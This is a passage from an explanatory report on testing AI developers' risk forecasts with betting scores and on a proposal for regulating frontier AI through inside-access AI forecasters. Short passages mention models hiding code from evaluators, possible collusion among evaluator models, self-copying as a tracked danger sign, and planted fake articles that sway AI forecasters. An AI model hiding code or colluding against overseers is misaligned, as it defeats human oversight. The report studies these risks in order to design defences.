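By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

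Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The group median was considerably more accurate than the typical member. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a verifier can't settle the argument about catastrophe by siding with whoever has the better record.

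The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes about AI progress. In spring 2026, it forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

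Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives another case from the same panel. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. If outside forecasters tend to expect slow progress, a verifier should be less reassured when they agree with a developer's low estimate of a future model's abilities.

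Forecasts of danger depend on these forecasts of progress. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

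These figures can be coherent. Suppose one expert held the median views and gave a 5% chance that AI would match the virologists in time. The overall risk of 0.3% would then imply a risk of about 0.24% if AI didn't match them, which is reasonable. But most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This expert's numbers would have passed a coherence check even though one of them was badly mistaken.

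Later in 2025 the institute surveyed a different group about a slightly broader definition of the same danger. AI had by then matched the virologists, but the median was still 0.3%, well below the first group's conditional forecast of 1.5%. The two groups may have disagreed, so a verifier who wanted to know whether the first group had meant its conditional forecast would have to ask the same people again.

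The second group then made the opposite mistake about AI's abilities. It forecast the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. A verifier could confirm that this new estimate was coherent, well argued and independently produced without learning whether it was too high or too low.

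## How can a verifier test probabilities as outcomes arrive?

A verifier can test probabilities by betting against them, using the same kind of ticket that exposed inconsistent probabilities in the previous section. If the verifier keeps buying tickets at the developer's prices and multiplies its money many times over, the prices were probably wrong. The money can again be imaginary. Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes replacing most statistical significance tests with such bets.

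### Betting at the developer's odds

The verifier starts with one unit of capital and never risks more than it has. Suppose the developer keeps stating 1% and the verifier thinks 5% is nearer the truth. Before each outcome, the verifier stakes about 4% of its capital on the event. It loses the stake if the event doesn't happen, and its capital grows to five times what it was if the event does.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios, 5%/1% for an event and 95%/99% for a non-event. After two events and 20 non-events, the verifier holds about 11 units. A third event raises this to about 55. Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

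Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the forecasts are right, a verifier that starts with one unit and bets at the forecast odds without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. Bets at correct odds gain nothing on average, so the verifier's expected capital stays at one unit, even if it plans to quit as soon as it has 20. If it had more than a 5% chance of quitting with 20, its expected capital would exceed one. In general, the chance of ever reaching C units is at most 1/C.

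An ordinary 5% significance test gives this protection only for one look at a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every outcome and stops at the first significant result will raise far more false alarms. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), the error rate of a conventional method under repeated checking rose well above 5% and kept rising. A betting verifier can check every day, continue for another year, or add new kinds of questions without losing this protection, as long as it declares each bet before the outcome.

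The verifier can also report the highest capital it reached, even if it later lost some of that capital. *E-values* (2019) notes that one divided by this maximum is a valid p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, so a peak of 55 gives a p-value of about 0.018. "E-value" is the modern name for a betting score. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a non-negative statistic that averages at most one when the hypothesis under test is true.

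A verifier's losses don't show that the developer's probabilities are right. After 22 forecasts without an event, the verifier's capital is 0.40, which favours 1% over 5% but is little evidence for or against 2%. After a low score, Shafer advises trying a different bet next time.

The verifier must therefore choose its alternative carefully. Greenland (2021) replied to Shafer in *There are natural scores* that researchers need a reason, tied to the study's aims, for picking one betting score out of countless possible ones. A verifier that can't settle on 5% can divide its starting unit among several alternatives, such as 2%, 5% and 20%, and add up the results. Ville's limit still applies to the total, although each part starts smaller and takes longer to reach a given size.

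Shafer also suggests calculating an "implied target" in advance, which is roughly the capital the verifier can hope for if the alternative is true. When the alternative is 5% and the stated probability is 1%, the target is about 1.5 after ten forecasts, 5 after 40 and 27 after 80. At 40 forecasts a year, the verifier knows before starting that one year will probably be too short.

### Other kinds of bet

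Developers also forecast quantities, such as their next model's score on a benchmark. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests such forecasts by recording the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome falls. An outcome is at the 80th percentile if the forecaster gave an 80% chance to a result no higher than that. If the forecasts are calibrated, every percentile is equally likely. The verifier fits a distribution to the past percentiles and bets that the next one will come from it. If scores keep landing near the top of the developer's range, the verifier bets more on high percentiles.

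Arnold and colleagues motivate their approach with a weather forecaster whose new model errs in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six. A check at the end of the year may find nothing wrong, because the errors cancel. If she runs an ordinary test early because she noticed a problem, the test loses its guarantee. A betting test can catch the first run of errors in the middle of the year. Arnold and colleagues warn against staking everything on one outcome, since a bettor whose capital hits zero can't recover.

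Choe and Ramdas use bets to compare two forecasters by their Brier scores. In 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, they found that betting odds beat FiveThirtyEight by a tiny margin, between 0.0006 and 0.0027 points per game. The betting score against the hypothesis that the odds were no better was still 2,979. The odds' lead took about 10,000 games to become clear, which would be 250 years of outcomes for a forecaster who makes 40 forecasts a year. Both forecasters were good, and a verifier would need far fewer outcomes to expose a bad one.

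Choe and Ramdas stress that such a result describes the past record. It holds without assuming that the future will resemble the past, so it can't show which forecaster will do better next year. A verifier who expects the next model to differ greatly from the last has to argue separately that the record still applies.

### Delayed and simultaneous outcomes

A verifier can safely multiply the results of successive bets when the developer learns each outcome before making the next forecast. When the developer states ten probabilities at once, multiplying can count one success as ten, as in the earlier likelihood comparison. If all ten thresholds depend on the same breakthrough, which has a 1% chance each quarter, a developer that correctly states 1% for each has an 8% chance of triggering the alarm within eight quarters, above the promised 5%.

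The verifier can avoid this by averaging the ten results within each quarter and multiplying only across quarters. Averages of betting scores remain valid however closely the outcomes are linked, and *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that no other symmetric way of combining dependent scores does essentially better. To average, the verifier splits one stake evenly across the list. If it stakes a third of its capital on ten events priced at 1%, it keeps 0.67 of its capital if none happens, and multiplies it by 4 if one does and by 7.3 if two do. If the events are independent and each has a true probability of 5%, averaging typically takes about eight quarters to reach a score of 20, compared with just over seven for multiplying all the results.

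The other solution is for the verifier to ask the developer for a joint forecast of the number of crossings and make one bet per quarter against it. A developer that claims its thresholds are independent must accept bets that assume independence.

If each quarterly list has a one-year deadline, news may reveal who is winning before the bets are settled, and the verifier could exploit this by choosing when to stop. Arnold and colleagues sort the forecasts into streams, so that every forecast in a stream comes after the previous one has resolved. This example would need four streams, one for each quarter of the year. The verifier multiplies within each stream and averages across them. To keep the 5% limit while watching continuously, it averages the highest value each stream has reached and raises the alarm level from 20 to about 75. Two years of forecasts would put only two lists in each stream,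 so questions that resolve before the next list is due are much better.

### Can an uninformed forecaster survive?

An uninformed forecaster can survive if it knows how the verifier will bet before it states a probability. In Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, the verifier announces how much it would stake, and on which side, for every probability the forecaster might state. The stake has to change continuously with the forecast. The forecaster then has three possible moves:

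- If the verifier would stake nothing at some forecast, state that forecast.
- If the verifier would bet on the event at every forecast, say 100%.
- If the verifier would bet against the event at every forecast, say 0%.

The verifier can't gain in any of these cases, so its capital never rises. In the earlier example, the verifier bets on the event when the developer says less than 5%, against it when the developer says more, and not at all at 5%. An uninformed developer who knows this rule says 5%. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that when the betting rule is more complicated, a quick numerical search can find the forecast at which the verifier would stake nothing.

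If the verifier's stake jumps abruptly, the forecaster may have to randomise. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows that the forecaster can then attribute almost all of the verifier's gains to bad luck in its own random draws. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, found that this defence requires the forecasts to become ever more finely graded. For any method that rounds to a fixed grid, such as whole percentages, there is a test that can defeat it.

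A simpler remedy is for the verifier to collect the forecasts first, then choose its bets before the tests begin. This works because the non-random defence requires the verifier to disclose its strategy first, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* makes explicit. The theorems on manipulable tests still hold, because a developer with enough feedback who can guess the verifier's rule can prepare for it.

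An uninformed developer that wants its models to look safe can't keep saying 1% as crossings accumulate and still pass a betting test. It has to raise its stated probabilities to match the frequency of crossings. The test can therefore stop a developer from persistently understating a danger, even if it can't show that the developer knows anything. To look for knowledge, the verifier needs a rival forecaster to compare against. Choe and Ramdas included a version of Vovk and colleagues' method in their baseball comparison, where it lost clearly to the betting odds and did no better than saying 50% for every game.

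### A record that is hard to game

All these tests assume that the forecasts and outcomes are what they appear to be. A developer that can't win against the bets may still be able to influence the record of forecasts and outcomes.

Vague questions are the easiest to exploit. "The model can break into a defended network" might refer to one attempt or a hundred. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts, its chance of breaking in at least once is 2% with one attempt and 87% with a hundred. The question should therefore specify the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the deadline. It should also specify how to settle an unclear result, such as by using a named assessor's best estimate. Without such a rule, nobody could score a forecast against a result as uncertain as METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup.

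The developer should submit its forecasts before the tests and prove afterwards that it hasn't changed them. If it wants to keep them from the public until then, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if the file did. The file should include some random text, because otherwise anyone could recover a single percentage by trying all the possibilities. The developer should register only one file per list, since otherwise it could register dozens of versions and later reveal whichever one fitted the results.

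The verifier should choose the questions, because a developer that writes its own can fill the list with thresholds it knows its model won't reach. To save effort, the verifier can ask for forecasts on 40 thresholds and test ten drawn at random. It can also pick the ones where the developer's probability looks most mistaken. The betting test is still fair in that case, because the verifier can't expect to profit by betting against correct probabilities.

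The test must include every question asked. Suppose a model faces ten independent thresholds each quarter, each with a 5% chance of being crossed. Over two years it will cross four on average. If the developer may withdraw one question a quarter after seeing early results, it can reduce the average number of counted crossings to 0.8. The verifier must likewise count all of its bets. Shafer describes a scientist who makes 20 separate bets of $1, loses the first 19 and collects $20 on the last. She has staked $20 to get $20, so her score is 1, not the 20 she would get by counting only the last bet.

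Finally, an independent judge should decide the outcomes. The developer usually controls access to the model, so it could postpone a test until after the deadline, submit an earlier and weaker version, or give the judge too little time to get the model's best performance. The judge should test the version in use on a date fixed beforehand. The parties could also agree beforehand to count a threshold as crossed if the developer refuses the test, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate. Even then, the developer decides how to train the model, so it is partly forecasting its own decisions.

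### AI forecasters with inside access

A verifier could also get its rival forecasts from AI systems. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that governments regulate frontier AI this way. He argues that rules based on capabilities a model has already shown may take effect too late, and that companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create.

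Under the plan, a government agency or an outside body would build several "evaluators" on top of frontier models. Each would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer continued as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in developing more advanced models. Work could resume after a human audit, once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

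Every forecast would have to specify five things. Abaluck's example imagines a future OpenAI model:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
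| Causal role | The incident wouldn't have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Such events are too rare to show how well the evaluators forecast. Abaluck therefore proposes that they use the same template for "validation events", which happen often enough to score. These include model release dates, unreleased models' benchmark results, smaller security incidents, signs that models can copy themselves, and tests of how well models persuade people. Another candidate is how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human.

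Before regulators rely on the evaluators, Abaluck would require evidence that inside information lets the evaluators beat public forecasts, prediction markets and superforecasters on such questions. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, he would supplement their forecasts with less frequent human ones.

The plan has several defences against cheating. Developers wouldn't know which models were evaluating them, and the evaluators would come from different sources to make collusion harder. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in secure facilities without outbound network access and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Companies that hid important information could face large fines, lose their permission to train or deploy models, or be prosecuted. Abaluck concedes that it is probably impossible to stop AI models from ever hiding code from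 an evaluator. Planted evidence is another danger, since *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that one fake news article can change AI forecasters' answers.

He doesn't specify the trigger level, saying only that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action. If the dashboard tracks several dangers, a rule fixed in advance would combine their probabilities, perhaps by taking the largest.

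When evaluators state a high probability and the regulator pauses the deployment, nobody finds out whether they were right, so only low probabilities get tested. The regulator can still score the validation events, as long as their conditions don't depend on the decision to pause.

### Does accuracy on frequent events carry over?

AI forecasters have improved quickly on ordinary questions. Abaluck estimates from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts, that the best models of 2025 and 2026 are level with the median member of the public and behind superforecasters. His estimate is less favourable than Alexander's assessment that AI forecasters match or beat top humans. People answered only one set of ForecastBench questions, in July 2024, so Abaluck compared the newer models with them indirectly, through older models that took part in both periods.

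A forecaster can earn a very good average score while knowing little about rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the common ones, so its Brier score is 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but has some skill on the common ones, which lowers its score on those from 0.25 to 0.15. Its overall score is about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, even though the first forecaster would be more useful for predicting rare disasters.

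Calibration can mislead too. In another of their examples, one forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, while another gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the favourites wins, but the first forecaster looks better calibrated.

The questions are also unrepresentative of world events. Paleka and colleagues tabulated 6,402 ForecastBench questions and found that about half came from a single database of armed conflicts, and many of the others followed a few fixed templates. They saw little evidence that success on such benchmarks reflects a general ability to forecast. AI systems may also do well by copying prediction markets, but this mostly won't help them forecast secret projects or unprecedented disasters, where there is no well-informed crowd to copy.

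Errors in recording outcomes also matter more for rare events. In one of the group's earlier projects, automated checking of answers had an error rate of 1–5%. If a judge wrongly records 1% of non-events as events, an event with a true probability of 0.1% will seem to happen about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster rewarded for matching the record would learn to overstate the probability by a factor of 11.

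Carry-over is most plausible when the validation event is a step toward the disaster. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that a model can guide difficult laboratory work, a 5% chance that its safeguards then fail, and a 1% chance that somebody then uses it to cause an epidemic. Multiplying these gives 0.005%. Frequent tests can check only the first two numbers, and if the third is ten times too low, so is the final answer. In the forecasting tournament on existential risk, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, which is another reason for caution.

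### A two-year audit

In this version of the running example, the developer states a 1% chance for each of ten severe thresholds every quarter and says that they are independent. The verifier suspects that the true figure is 5%. Each quarter they follow the same steps:

1. The verifier chooses ten thresholds and fixes the wording, model version, number of attempts and deadline.
2. The developer gives the verifier a probability for each threshold and for each possible number of crossings, and publishes a hash of the file.
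3. The verifier deposits its bet with an independent judge before testing begins.
4. The judge tests the model and reports all ten results, counting any refused test as a crossing.
5. The verifier updates its capital and raises an alarm if it reaches 20.

Because the developer has claimed independence, the verifier can multiply the ten results. A quarter without crossings leaves it with 0.66 of its capital. One crossing multiplies the capital by 3.4, two by 18 and three by 94. A possible record looks like this:

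| Quarter | Crossings | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 27 |

The alarm amounts to a simple rule. It goes off if the model crosses at least three thresholds in the first year or at least four over the two years. The chance of that depends on the true probability:

| True probability of each crossing | Chance of an alarm within two years |
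|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 97% |

So the audit would almost certainly expose a developer that understated its risks tenfold and more often than not expose one that understated them fivefold, but it would usually miss a twofold understatement. It would also pass a developer that knew nothing about its models but had copied the correct base rate from earlier lists.

The judge's errors can hide an understatement or raise a false alarm against an accurate developer. If the judge misses half of the crossings, the chance of catching a fivefold understatement falls from 60% to 16%. If the judge wrongly reports a crossing in 1% of cases without one, a developer who correctly stated a 1% probability faces a 9% chance of an alarm.

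The verifier's position is even worse if one breakthrough decides all ten thresholds and the developer says so in its joint forecast, because the verifier then gets only one real bet per quarter. It needs two breakthroughs in the first seven quarters, which has a 4% chance if the true probability is 5% per quarter. But the developer can't safely invent a shared cause to protect itself. If it claims that the model will cross all ten thresholds or none, and the model crosses just one, then even a tiny bet on that supposedly impossible outcome would win an unlimited amount.

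The verifier can learn faster by betting on validation events with a separate account. Suppose the developer gives 10% to independent events that happen 25% of the time, and the verifier bets on 25%. The verifier's capital will typically reach 20 after about 32 questions, which takes less than a year at ten questions a quarter. With two accounts, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 10%. Raising both alarm levels to 40 limits it to 5%.

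The developer may also state a 0.1% chance that its models will contribute to more than $1 billion of damage in a given year. That adds only two outcomes to the audit, one for each year. If the true probability is 1% a year, there is a 98% chance that no such event occurs in either year. If one does occur, a verifier that bet on 1% would multiply its capital by ten, which is still not enough to raise the alarm.
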